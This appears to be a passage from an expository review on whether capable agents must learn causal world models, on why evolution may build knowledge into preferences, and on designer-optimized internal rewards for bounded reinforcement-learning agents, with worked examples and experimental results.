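An optimal robot switches from waiting to gripping at k = 8, so the observer estimates the probability as 8/10. Any true value between about 0.74 and 0.84 would produce the same switch, and more attempts would narrow the range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might still wait at k = 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, but it could not wait at k = 9, so the observer's estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9.

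N attempts require a goal of depth 2N + 1. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.06. The same bound holds at a depth of 901 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible chance of success. So even an agent that usually fails must have a policy that reflects the environment accurately, if it meets this standard on long enough goals. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

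The bound is much less useful for rare events. If one berry in a hundred is poisonous, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 guarantee an error of no more than 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of poison. An agent can therefore meet the standard without knowing about the poison at all, even though that could be the most important fact about the berry for an animal.

Richens and colleagues also show that the result does not hold for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. An animal that looks one step ahead and wants adequate vitamins will eat the berry if eating it gives a 0.8 chance of getting them and leaving it gives a 0.5 chance. It will also eat the berry if the chances are 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice shows which action is better but puts no useful limit on either probability. The theorem therefore does not cover agents with the shortest planning depth,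 which are among those for which intermediate utilities look most attractive.

The experiments tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much experience it had, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggested that good average performance might be enough to recover the probabilities accurately.

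The two theorems require an agent to have different knowledge. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a tank always change together. If the tank itself stays fixed, an agent with many goals only has to predict both readings after each action, without knowing whether temperature drives pressure or the reverse. The agent does need to know this if someone may install a device that controls the pressure directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

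### Average performance and hidden states

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average. The agent may choose at random, and may do badly on some goals as long as its average regret is low. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. The observer sets the same kind of goal as before, records how often the agent picks each prediction, and adds up the results over all values of k.

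The proof depends on how much a wrong choice costs. If the better prediction has probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Picking the worse prediction at k = 8 in the robot example would add 0.40 to the agent's regret. If the two predictions had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the wrong choice would add only 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, but it can get close ones wrong.

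For any γ between 0 and ½, which sets how clear a case has to be, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

√((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)) / √N + δ̄ × (1 + 2γ) / (4γ),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of attempts and δ̄ is the average regret. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.04, the second part is 0.06. With 100 attempts, the first part is about 0.17. Longer goals reduce the first part but not the second, whereas in the worst-case theorem long enough goals could make up for any failure rate below 1. This is the price of the weaker assumption. An agent that is good on average may have a few serious gaps in its knowledge, and longer goals do not guarantee that they will show.

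Nayebi also covers agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. The observer asks such an agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Low average regret again means the agent must usually bet correctly when the answer is clear. But simple bets do not reveal the probability of an event implied by the agent's policy, because it makes sense to bet on rain whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9.

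The observer can estimate the probability of an event by letting the agent choose between betting on it and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lottery's chance is 0.7, the agent should choose the lottery when the chance of rain is 0.6 and bet on rain when it is 0.9. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the average squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this limit is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

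Such an agent also needs a memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but have opposite best bets. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories will bet the same way in both cases, and will do badly in at least one. If this happens often and the right bets are clear, its average regret cannot be low.

Even if any of these methods recovered the transition probabilities perfectly, those probabilities would not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. They describe the likely outcomes of eating a berry or leaving it, but not whether a particular animal that ate the berry and survived would have died if it had left it.

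### How much the policy for one goal reveals

All these results require either many goals or many changes to the environment. The best policy for a single goal contains much less information, and one can calculate the amount exactly in a simple case.

Take an environment with n states and m actions, and suppose that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the start. The agent's reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, and the agent maximizes its total discounted reward. Swapping the labels of two actions in some state gives another equally likely environment, in which the best policy is the same apart from the swap. So all m^n policies that assign one action to each state are equally likely to be the best one. Ties have probability zero, which means that the environment determines the best policy. Learning which policy is best therefore provides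 exactly

n × log₂ m

bits of Shannon information about the environment. The result is the same for every reward that is not constant. If the reward is constant, every policy is equally good and optimality reveals nothing.

A policy that picks one of 5 actions in each of 20 states takes about 46 bits to write down. The transition probabilities contain 1,900 independent numbers, which would take thousands of bits to write to two decimal places. An agent with one goal in one unchanging environment can therefore act perfectly while its policy reflects only a small part of the causal model. A complete model would let it do many other things, but it might never need to.

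Many agents are good at more than one goal but not at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents perform better at some tasks than others, so it links each guarantee to a particular transition. If an agent is good at goals that depend on what happens when it grips a part, an observer can learn about gripping from its choices, but not necessarily about anything else.

### Recoverable information and a stored model

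The theorems show that an agent's policy contains certain information. They are meant to support a view about how the agent should store that information, but they fall far short of establishing it. Richens and colleagues point out that their result does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Levine similarly notes that the earlier theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all.

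A robot could have no model of gripping, only a long table that lists a first action for every goal. If the entries are right, the observer can recover the probability of 0.8 by questioning this robot as well as by questioning one that calculates each answer. The table could also contain a number for each action under each goal, which would make it a store of derived values. The theorems apply equally to all of these designs, so they cannot show that one is better.

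A table would probably be a poor choice for an agent with many goals, because it needs an entry for each one. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 50 attempts, k can take 51 values for each combination, so the observer can choose from 102,000 goals. The table therefore needs 102,000 entries, while a model needs 1,900 probabilities. However, an agent with a model has to do more calculation, since it works out its answer each time.

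The computation that planning requires also limits the claim that a causal model serves any goal. An agent could in principle work out the best policy from the model, but a bounded agent, such as the animal that looks only one step past the berry, may not be able to. A policy must contain a model to perform well across many long goals, but having a model does not guarantee good performance.

The theorems also assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. In the farmer example, the observer can infer a probability of 0.2 from the switch at 0.625 only because the payoffs for rice and wheat are known. If a successful rice crop were worth twice as much to the farmer as a successful wheat crop, the same switch would imply a different probability. The theorems take the utilities as given, so they do not remove the freedom to trade probabilities against utilities.

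The theorem about many goals requires that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which rules out death, one of the cases that matter most to living things. It also requires the agent to succeed at goals that involve repeating the same action many times and counting the results. An animal that eats one kind of berry in one kind of wood faces a much narrower range of tasks.

The theorems show at most that an agent must acquire the information in a causal model, one way or another, if it has to do well at many long-term goals or in an environment that may change in many ways. Richens and colleagues infer that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. A designer therefore has good reason to build the model explicitly, since the agent has to learn it anyway and an explicit model is easier to inspect and reuse. The theorems offer much less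 guidance for an agent that has only a few tasks and lacks either the data to learn the model or the time to plan with it, which are the conditions under which many animals evolved.

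## The case for putting inherited knowledge in the utility function

People and other animals want food, warmth and sex for their own sake, even though an animal with a good causal model would seem to need only a desire for offspring. Natural selection favours the animals that leave the most descendants, and such an animal could treat food, warmth and sex as means to that end. Rayo and Robson point out that people will even give up offspring for other goods, and that birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen.

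The economists who study this puzzle disagree about what knowledge the individual lacks and whether an inherited liking can fully make up for it.

### Learning from a handful of births

The simplest version of the argument is about sample size. Robson (2001) observes in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an individual produces only a few offspring, so an animal that judged its choices by the births that followed would have very little to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once and then commits to whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9, and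 the two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

An animal born with a liking for A always chooses it and has 1.67 offspring on average. An animal that experiments averages 1.56 after it has committed to an option. If these rates held for twenty generations, the line born with the liking would be almost four times as large as the experimenter's. The liking is reliable because it reflects the results of a great many ancestors, each of whom had only a few offspring. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* adds that reproductive success takes longer to unfold than the animal's own life, so the animal could not wait for the full result.

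Robson compares these likings to the scores in a chess program such as Deep Blue. The program can search only a few moves ahead, so it scores the positions it reaches by which pieces are left and how they are arranged. A programmer could derive those scores from a statistical analysis of many complete games, so that they would reflect how much each piece contributes to winning.

Likings can also help an animal to learn. Robson considers a two-armed bandit problem, in which an animal chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. The animal's utility for each level of consumption matches the rate at which that level produces offspring, so it gets feedback from every meal, not just from every birth. It tries the gambles in turn and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. When the total is large enough, it settles on the gamble that is ahead.

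Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that keeping such a total takes a good memory, which distant ancestors may not have had. He thinks it more plausible that the animal repeats a choice that satisfied it and switches after one that did not. He is right that an animal following this rule can go on switching forever, but it still does better than chance. Suppose two kinds of fruit satisfy an animal with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. With Vromen's rule, the animal picks the better fruit 71% of the time. It is satisfied by 71% of its meals, compared with 65% if it chose at random and 80% if it always picked the better fruit. His objection weakens Robson's claim that the animal's behaviour would be optimal, but an animal with a poor memory still benefits from using a feeling of satisfaction to guide its choices.

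### How strong a liking should be

Samuelson and Swinkels ask how strong an animal's inherited liking should be if the animal also has some understanding of its situation. In their model, an animal meets an opportunity, such as a meal, and either accepts or rejects it. It succeeds (for example, it survives long enough to reproduce) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next.

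The animal receives a signal a about p and a signal b about q. It turns each signal into an estimated probability using a rule φ, which gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. The animal must use this same rule for all its signals, even if some are far more reliable than others.

Success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. The act of accepting adds a further utility y, which may be negative. Let

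δ = φ(a) − φ(b)

be the advantage of accepting as the animal estimates it, and let Δ = p − q be the true advantage. The animal accepts when y + δ is greater than zero.

Samuelson and Swinkels look for the value of y that gives the highest chance of success, since animals with that value will come to dominate the population. They prove that it satisfies

E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0.

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of accepting on those occasions when the animal is exactly indifferent. To see why it must be zero, consider a small increase in y. This changes the animal's decision only when δ is just below −y, where the animal now accepts instead of rejecting. If f is the probability density of δ, the chance of success changes at the rate

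f(−y) × E{Δ | δ = −y}.

If this is positive, a stronger liking would be better, and if it is negative, a weaker one would be, so the best y is where it is zero. The proof assumes that the average true advantage never falls as the animal's estimate rises, which rules out a second peak. The assumption also means that small mutations in the right direction always help, so selection can reach the best value step by step.

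So y should be zero if the animal is right, on average, about the cases that look evenly balanced to it, because a liking is useful only to correct a mistake. The first berry-eating animal knows all four probabilities, so it needs no liking for berries. An animal that sees no benefit in berries needs a liking of 0.09, and one that always puts the benefit at 0.05 needs a liking of 0.04. Similarly, Samuelson and Swinkels note that animals need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

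### Why only the close cases matter

The size of an animal's mistakes may vary from case to case, and the best liking depends only on its mistakes when it is nearly indifferent, which can be quite different from its average mistake. Suppose that when the animal estimates an option's advantage as δ, the true advantage is 0.05 + 0.5δ on average. If δ is usually about 0.3, the true advantage is usually about 0.2, so the animal tends to overrate the option by 0.1. But when δ is −0.1, the true advantage is zero on average, so the best liking, y, is 0.1. This liking pushes the animal further towards an option that it already tends to overrate, because the animal underrates the option in close cases.

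If the animal's estimates carried less information, so that the true advantage was 0.05 + 0.1δ, the best liking would rise to 0.5. Samuelson and Swinkels use this effect to explain why people find it almost impossible to go without blinking for more than a few seconds. People are unlikely to have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea, so the urge to blink overrides almost anything they believe.

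Another example shows how much a liking can help. The probability p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it perfectly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it, b, is pure noise, also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The animal takes both signals at face value, so δ = p − b.

If δ has some value t, then p is equally likely to be anywhere from t to 1 when t is positive, and anywhere from 0 to 1 + t when t is negative. Its average is (1 + t)/2 in both cases, so

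E{Δ | δ = t} = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2.

This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best liking is y = 1/3. The density of δ is 1 − |t|, and the animal's chance of success for a liking between 0 and 1 is

1/3 + ∫ (1/6 + t/2)(1 − |t|) dt,

where the integral runs from −y to 1.

| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No liking (y = 0) | 0.500 |
| Liking equal to the average advantage of accepting (y = 1/6) | 0.519 |
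| Best liking (y = 1/3) | 0.525 |
| Irresistible liking (y = 1 or more) | 0.500 |
| No liking, but knows that q is 1/3 | 0.556 |

The best liking is twice the average advantage of accepting, and it recovers a little under half of what the animal loses by not knowing q. With no liking, the animal does no better than one that accepts every time, because it gives the noise about q as much weight as its perfect information about p.

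An animal can be right about both options on average and still need a correction. In a third example, q is always 1/4, and the animal's signal about it is spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so its estimate is right on average. p also averages 1/4, but it is usually small and occasionally large, and the animal observes it perfectly. The two options can look equal only when p is below 1/2, which rules out the large values. When they do look equal, p averages only about 0.18, which is less than q, so accepting is a mistake and the best y is negative.

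### Why a better rule would not remove the need

Selection could also change φ, the rule by which the animal reads its signals. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this would not make likings unnecessary. Without a liking, an animal using any rule that gives higher estimates for higher signals accepts exactly when a is greater than b. In the example with q = 1/3, every such rule gives a success rate of 0.500.

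The animal can do better with a small liking for accepting and a rule that separates signals below 1/3 finely but gives almost the same estimate to all signals above 1/3. It will then accept nearly always when p is above 1/3, and when p is below 1/3 it will accept only if the noisy signal is lower than p. Its chance of success approaches 0.549, close to the 0.556 it could achieve if it knew q. So the best single rule still needs a liking, but the liking has much less to correct.

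This combination suits only one value of q, but animals face many kinds of situation. Samuelson and Swinkels show that if q differs between these kinds, a given rule can make the liking unnecessary for at most one value of q. For every other value, selection will favour some liking or aversion.

### The steak and the hunt

How well an animal judges the same thing may depend on its circumstances. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that is ready to eat with one that a hunter would have to go out and get. Herds move and dangers change quickly, so a hunter who thinks a trip is too risky is often right. But the danger of famine stays much the same over evolutionary time. Someone who has always had plenty of food may be wrong to decide that a ready-to-eat steak isn't worth eating, because a famine could still come next year.

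A liking for steak strong enough to make people eat whenever they can will also send them on hunts they should avoid. Selection could in principle give hunting and eating entirely separate utilities, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that what it takes to get food changes too fast for that. Whether the steak is in front of the person is a more reliable cue, so they allow a utility z for turning down an option that is present to the senses. The push towards eating is then y on the hunt and y − z when the steak is at hand. They call this choice-set dependence, because the value of one option depends on what else is on offer.

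In one of their numerical examples, rejecting always succeeds with probability 1/2, but the animal's signal about it is noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The animal observes p perfectly. On the hunt, p varies between 1/8 and 1, and with a steak at hand, only between 3/8 and 3/4. The average is 9/16 in both cases.

When the animal is indifferent on the hunt, b = p + y. Since b cannot exceed 1, p must lie between 1/8 and 1 − y. The average of that range is 1/2 when y = 1/8. When the steak is at hand, the same reasoning gives a range from 3/8 to 1 − (y − z), so y − z = 3/8 and z = −1/4. The best utility function therefore gives a mild pleasure of 1/8 for eating steak and a discomfort of 1/4 for leaving one uneaten. It favors steak less strongly on the hunt because p varies more there, which makes the animal's own observation more valuable.

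If hunts and ready meals are equally common and the animal has to use the same push for both, the best value is about 0.27, which is too strong for hunts and too weak for ready meals. This compromise lowers the animal's chance of success by only about 0.003 in this example, so the advantage of choice-set dependence can be small.

The discomfort creates a problem of self-control. An animal that turns down a meal gets an expected utility of about 0.5 if the meal was out of sight and 0.25 if it was in front of it, although its chance of success is the same. It would therefore make some effort to avoid seeing food it was going to refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of cashews, which are easy to leave in the pantry but hard to resist on the table. They suggest that impatience may serve a similar purpose. The pleasure of eating is immediate and most of its consequences come later, so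 an extra discount on everything after the present gives the inherited liking more weight in decisions about eating. It makes much less difference to decisions about hunting, where nearly all the benefits are in the future.

Poorer information does not always call for a stronger correction. Samuelson and Swinkels give a counterexample in which an animal is better informed in one situation than in another, yet only the better-informed choice needs correcting. This makes the theory harder to test, because predicting whether a given temptation should exist requires knowing what mistakes people's ancestors made in close cases, and nobody has measured those.

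### Combining ancestral and local information

Rayo and Robson assume that the individual interprets evidence correctly but lacks some of it. They model evolution as a principal, Nature, and the individual as its agent. Nature's signal, s, represents some lasting feature of the environment that selection has had time to shape the utility function to fit. The individual observes a local signal, t, such as how much game there is this season.

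Rayo and Robson arrive at a utility function that depends on s but not on t by rejecting two alternatives as unrealistic. In the first, individuals are born knowing s, so a desire for offspring alone would be enough. But people are not born knowing that a mate's compatible immune system matters for their children's health, though mates with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good to them. In the second, the utility function depends on every detail of t, so it could reward the best action in each circumstance and the individual would be an automaton. But people do draw conclusions from what they observe.

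In their main example the individual chooses an amount x, and the ideal amount is σ. Fitness is

F = −(x − σ)².

Both signals equal σ plus an independent, normally distributed error. The errors have variance v(s) for the ancestral signal and v(t) for the local one, and nothing else is known about σ. The best estimate of σ, and so the best choice, is a weighted average of the signals:

x\* = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/v(s)) / (1/v(s) + 1/v(t)).

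The precision of a signal is one divided by its variance, so λ is the ancestral signal's share of the total precision.

The individual does not know s, but it will choose x\* if its utility function is

U = F − (λ/(1 − λ)) × (x − s)².

To check this, write k for λ/(1 − λ). Given t alone, the individual expects F to be −(x − t)² − v(t). It therefore chooses x to maximize

−(x − t)² − v(t) − k(x − s)².

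Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (t + ks)/(1 + k), which equals (1 − λ)t + λs. The weight k also equals v(t)/v(s), the ratio of the two variances. The liking for s should be strong if local evidence is poor compared with ancestral experience and should disappear if ancestral experience is worthless.

Suppose an individual must decide how much to eat before winter. Ancestral experience suggests 20 units, with a variance of 4, and local evidence suggests 30, with a variance of 16. Then λ is 0.8 and k is 4, so the individual eats 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 units. Its expected squared error is 3.2, compared with 16 if it relied only on local evidence and 4 if it always ate 20. The individual believes 30 would be best for its offspring, but it prefers to stay close to 20, so it acts on the information in s without holding it as a belief.

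Rayo and Robson prove a general version, in which the best utility function is fitness plus a term that depends only on s and the action. They assume that each action has diminishing returns, that higher signals indicate a higher σ, that a higher σ makes more of every action worthwhile, and that doing more of one action never makes another less valuable. When there is a single action, each amount x is the best choice given s and some particular local evidence. An individual with only that local evidence would expect its fitness to rise or fall at some rate as it went past x. The extra term has an equal and opposite slope at x, so the two cancel and the individual stops there. They also show that a utility function that depends only on offspring can be right for at most one value of s.

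The two models reach different conclusions about how much a liking can achieve. In Rayo and Robson's model, the utility function can take any shape over the individual's actions and the individual weighs its own evidence correctly, so it makes the best choice possible given all the information. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the utility function can only assign a single number to each act and the animal misreads its evidence. A liking then improves the animal's choices but leaves them short of the ideal, and it can produce odd behaviour such as avoiding the sight of cashews. Real animals probably suffer from both ignorance and misjudgement, so the optimum in Rayo and Robson's model is best read as an upper limit on what a liking can do.

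Both models predict that the strength of a liking depends on what the individual doesn't understand. In 2013 Rayo and Robson wrote that it depends on both an outcome's importance and the individual's ignorance of that importance, but in their 2014 revision they emphasized ignorance alone. They illustrated the idea in the earlier draft with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though the rivers are more dangerous in total. People rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, whatever the local conditions, but they often have good reasons to cross a river.

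The model also covers learning from others. Suppose a second individual sees what the first one chose and has its own local signal, as precise as the first one's. The first choice already reflects s, so the second individual can do as well as possible by combining that choice with its own signal. The right weight on the other's choice is

(1/v(s) + 1/v(t)) / (1/v(s) + 2/v(t)).

The weight the second individual should give the other's choice ranges from 1/2, when ancestral experience is worthless, to nearly 1, when it is very precise. In the winter example the weight is 5/6, so if the other chooses 22 units and the second individual's own evidence points to 28, it should eat (5/6) × 22 + (1/6) × 28 = 23. A preference for staying close to the other's choice produces this behaviour. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka on monkeys. The monkeys had no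 inborn fear of snakes but quickly learned it by seeing another monkey react to one with fear. It was much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way.

### The limited range of feeling

In these models, utility can take any value and the individual notices even the smallest difference. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, instead treat happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions, with limited range and resolution. In their 2005 draft, happiness must lie between 0 and 1, and the individual can't rank two actions if their expected happiness differs by less than a threshold ε.

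Suppose a forager can choose among many places to look for fruit. The best place yields 50 fruits on average, luck adds or subtracts about 5, and ε is 0.02. If happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, each fruit adds 0.01, so the forager can't tell the best place from one that averages 48.

Rayo and Becker prove that the best happiness function is a single step, 0 below some yield and 1 above it. As ε becomes small, the step moves to the average yield of the best action. With the step at 50, the forager still can't distinguish the best place from one that yields about 49.75, but its comparison is eight times as precise as before because the step uses the whole range of happiness to separate yields close to the best one. If extreme feelings strain the body, the best function is a smoother S-shaped curve.

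A fixed step fails when conditions change. If a good season raises the best yield to 80 and the step stays at 50, any place that yields more than about 60 feels as good as the best one, so the step has to move. If yields drift at random from one period to the next, the step works best at the previous yield. If neighbours share good and bad luck, their average yield is a better guide. Rayo and Becker derive both habituation and the tendency to compare oneself with others from this. In their model, average happiness stays the same however plentiful the fruit becomes.

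This limits the case for storing knowledge in the utility function. A scale with a narrow range can't represent the lasting value of many things and also distinguish finely between current options. Rayo and Becker assume a single measure of success that already weighs fruit against danger and everything else, so knowledge of those trade-offs must come from outside the happiness scale. The position of their moving step also depends on a forecast of what the forager can achieve, which is the kind of knowledge a causal model contains.

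### Whether selection could build the facts into beliefs

The case for inherited likings depends mainly on the claim that animals cannot inherit the same knowledge in the form of beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that the restriction to one rule for reading signals is critical. Without it, selection could give the animal correct beliefs and a desire for success alone, and adding inherited likings could not improve on that.

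Their model does not show that the correction has to be a liking. An animal that overestimated its chance of success from accepting by 1/3 would make the same choices as one with a liking of 1/3. They favor the liking only because they assume that selection can attach a number to eating steak but can't give the animal a special rule for judging evidence about steak. This assumption is questionable because a brain must already recognize steak to like it, and the same recognition could in principle trigger a different way of reading the evidence.

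Samuelson and Swinkels reply that selection can adjust a taste for carrots far more easily than it can build in knowledge about vitamin A. An animal born with such knowledge would also have to inherit the right speed of learning for each subject, so that it revised its views quickly about migrating herds but slowly about famine. Larger brains also use more energy, make birth more dangerous and lengthen childhood. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that an animal must have few rules compared with the situations it meets. Their argument is plausible for something as intricate as nutrition, but less convincing for a simple fact, such as that snakes are dangerous, because inheriting it as an expectation might take no more machinery than inheriting it as a fear.

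Learning can sometimes replace inherited knowledge, but not when mistakes are fatal and give no warning. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once. But a person who eats it will almost certainly survive and never touch it again, while someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying and learns nothing from the safe crossings. This may be why many people fear snakes even when they have heard that a particular one is harmless, but few fear mushrooms.

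People can also learn from their own preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a pregnant woman who develops a distaste for some food has reason to suspect that it is harmful, even if she doesn't know why. If she acts on both the new belief and the old distaste, she may count the same evidence twice. Some inherited preferences are also outdated, such as a taste for putting on fat before winter.

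Rayo and Robson's model gives even less reason to prefer likings to beliefs, because an individual born knowing s would make exactly the same choices as one whose utility function reflects s. Selection would therefore favour neither. Rayo and Robson accept this, and suggest that the use of utility may be a harmless historical accident. Their theorem shows that likings can take the place of inherited beliefs. The argument that likings actually do so rests on observations of what people seem to know at birth.

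*Recent Developments in Evolution* warns that evolutionary models can too easily explain behaviour by building it in, and expresses the hope that evolutionary foundations will impose some discipline. Vromen thinks Robson's work lacks this discipline. Robson compares creatures that have utilities and choose flexibly with creatures whose genes determine every choice, but gives no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with such automata. Vromen adds that Robson overlooks the possibility that genes shape how animals learn. An animal might inherit a readiness to draw some conclusions more easily than others, rather than a fixed fear or a fixed belief. Cook and Mineka's monkeys fit this description at least as well as they fit Rayo and Robson's model, since they would have behaved the same way if they had inherited a readiness to believe that snakes are dangerous.

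## The case for giving a limited artificial agent a different reward

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its reward, much as natural selection shapes what animals want, and can run the alternatives and compare them. An agent that plans or learns badly may meet the designer's objective better if its internal reward is for something else. For example, a robot with these limits may collect more worms with a different reward than with the obvious one of one point per worm.

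### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the designer's task as an optimization problem. An agent G, with a given way of learning and planning, pursues an internal reward R in an environment M. This produces a history h, and the designer's objective gives that history a score F(h). The optimal reward is

R\* = arg max E[F(h) | G pursues R in M],

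where the maximum is over all the rewards that the designer is considering. If the agent might face any of several environments, the designer averages the score over them.

The optimal reward need not resemble the objective, because the designer uses the reward R only to steer the agent and the objective F only to score the result. If F is one of the candidate rewards, the optimal reward cannot score worse than F, but whether it scores better depends on the agent. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) compares a bounded agent that pursues the designer's objective, the same agent with an optimized reward, and an unbounded agent. The optimized reward can close some of the gap between the bounded agent and the unbounded one. It cannot improve the unbounded agent, which already gets the best possible score by pursuing the objective. Designers should therefore have less to gain from a different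 reward as their agents become more capable.

One of Sorg's examples shows how far the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's objective. A simulated agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. It learns by trial and error over a fixed lifetime and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its lifetime is between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward then heavily penalizes eating fish, the result the designer values most. This penalty reflects the agent's limited time. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favours fish and penalizes eating worms. An agent that pursues the designer's objective does not switch to fishing until its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps.

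A reward can also encode what many environments have in common and leave the agent to learn the rest. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes, whose positions varied between environments. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still favoured opening boxes, a useful habit in all of these environments, so the agent had already learned where its own boxes were when the food appeared. Rayo and Robson's model divides ancestral and local information in much the same way.

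### Experiments with limited foragers

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird in a nine-square grid divided by walls into three corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten per step. The bird builds a causal model by counting how often each action has led to each result, and uses the model to plan.

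In the first experiment the bird could see the worm, and Sorg and colleagues varied its planning depth from 0 to 9. From the worst position, a bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. With a smaller planning depth it often finds no reward in any of its plans, so it moves at random. The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird had not tried recently,

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. The reward is 0 if it did so one step ago and 0.9 if it did so ten steps ago. They then searched for the best weights on recency and eating at each depth.

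At planning depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. At depths 8 and 9 the designer's objective already produces optimal behaviour. The optimized reward helped at the depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In the second experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as necessary but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also treated its current observation as a complete description of the world, so its model had no record of which corridors it had just checked. With the designer's objective it ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, because it expected food wherever it had found some before and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 700 times as many. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, and with these the planning bird ate about one worm every 13 steps. An unbounded bird, which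 remembered where it had looked since its last meal, needed about nine steps per worm.

The recency reward made up for a missing memory. The bird with the optimized reward had a record of its recent actions that the other bird lacked, so the experiment did not compare storing the same knowledge in two different places. The unbounded bird kept a similar record in its causal model and did better still, but planning with such a model takes much more computation.

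In the next two experiments the bird's causal model was wrong in one place. The Dark Room world has a room of two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. With the designer's objective, the bird kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model gave it some chance of coming out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for situations where the model's recent predictions had been wrong. They also added a small reward for actions the bird had rarely tried, so that it would build a model.

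The penalty should reflect errors in the model, not the random failure of one move in ten. A correct model predicts success with probability 0.9. Its error is 0.1 when the move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, and over many moves these errors average zero. But if a model gives even odds of leaving a room on either side, and the bird always leaves on the same side, the error for that side is 0.5 every time. The penalty is based on the square of a running average of the errors, so it stays small for moves that are merely unreliable.

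The Windy world has a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. In the fan's square, 95% of moves fail. The bird's model wrongly assumes that the worm's position doesn't affect how the bird moves, so with the designer's objective the bird tries to push past the fan.

| World | Random moves | Designer's objective | Optimized reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (unbounded) |
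| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best detour) |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best detour) |

The scores are worms eaten per step. In the Dark Room and Windy worlds, the comparison agent is the best one that takes the long way round. An unbounded bird could keep track of its position and cross the dark room, but Sorg and colleagues do not report its score. The optimized reward may therefore be further from the best possible result than it appears in the table.

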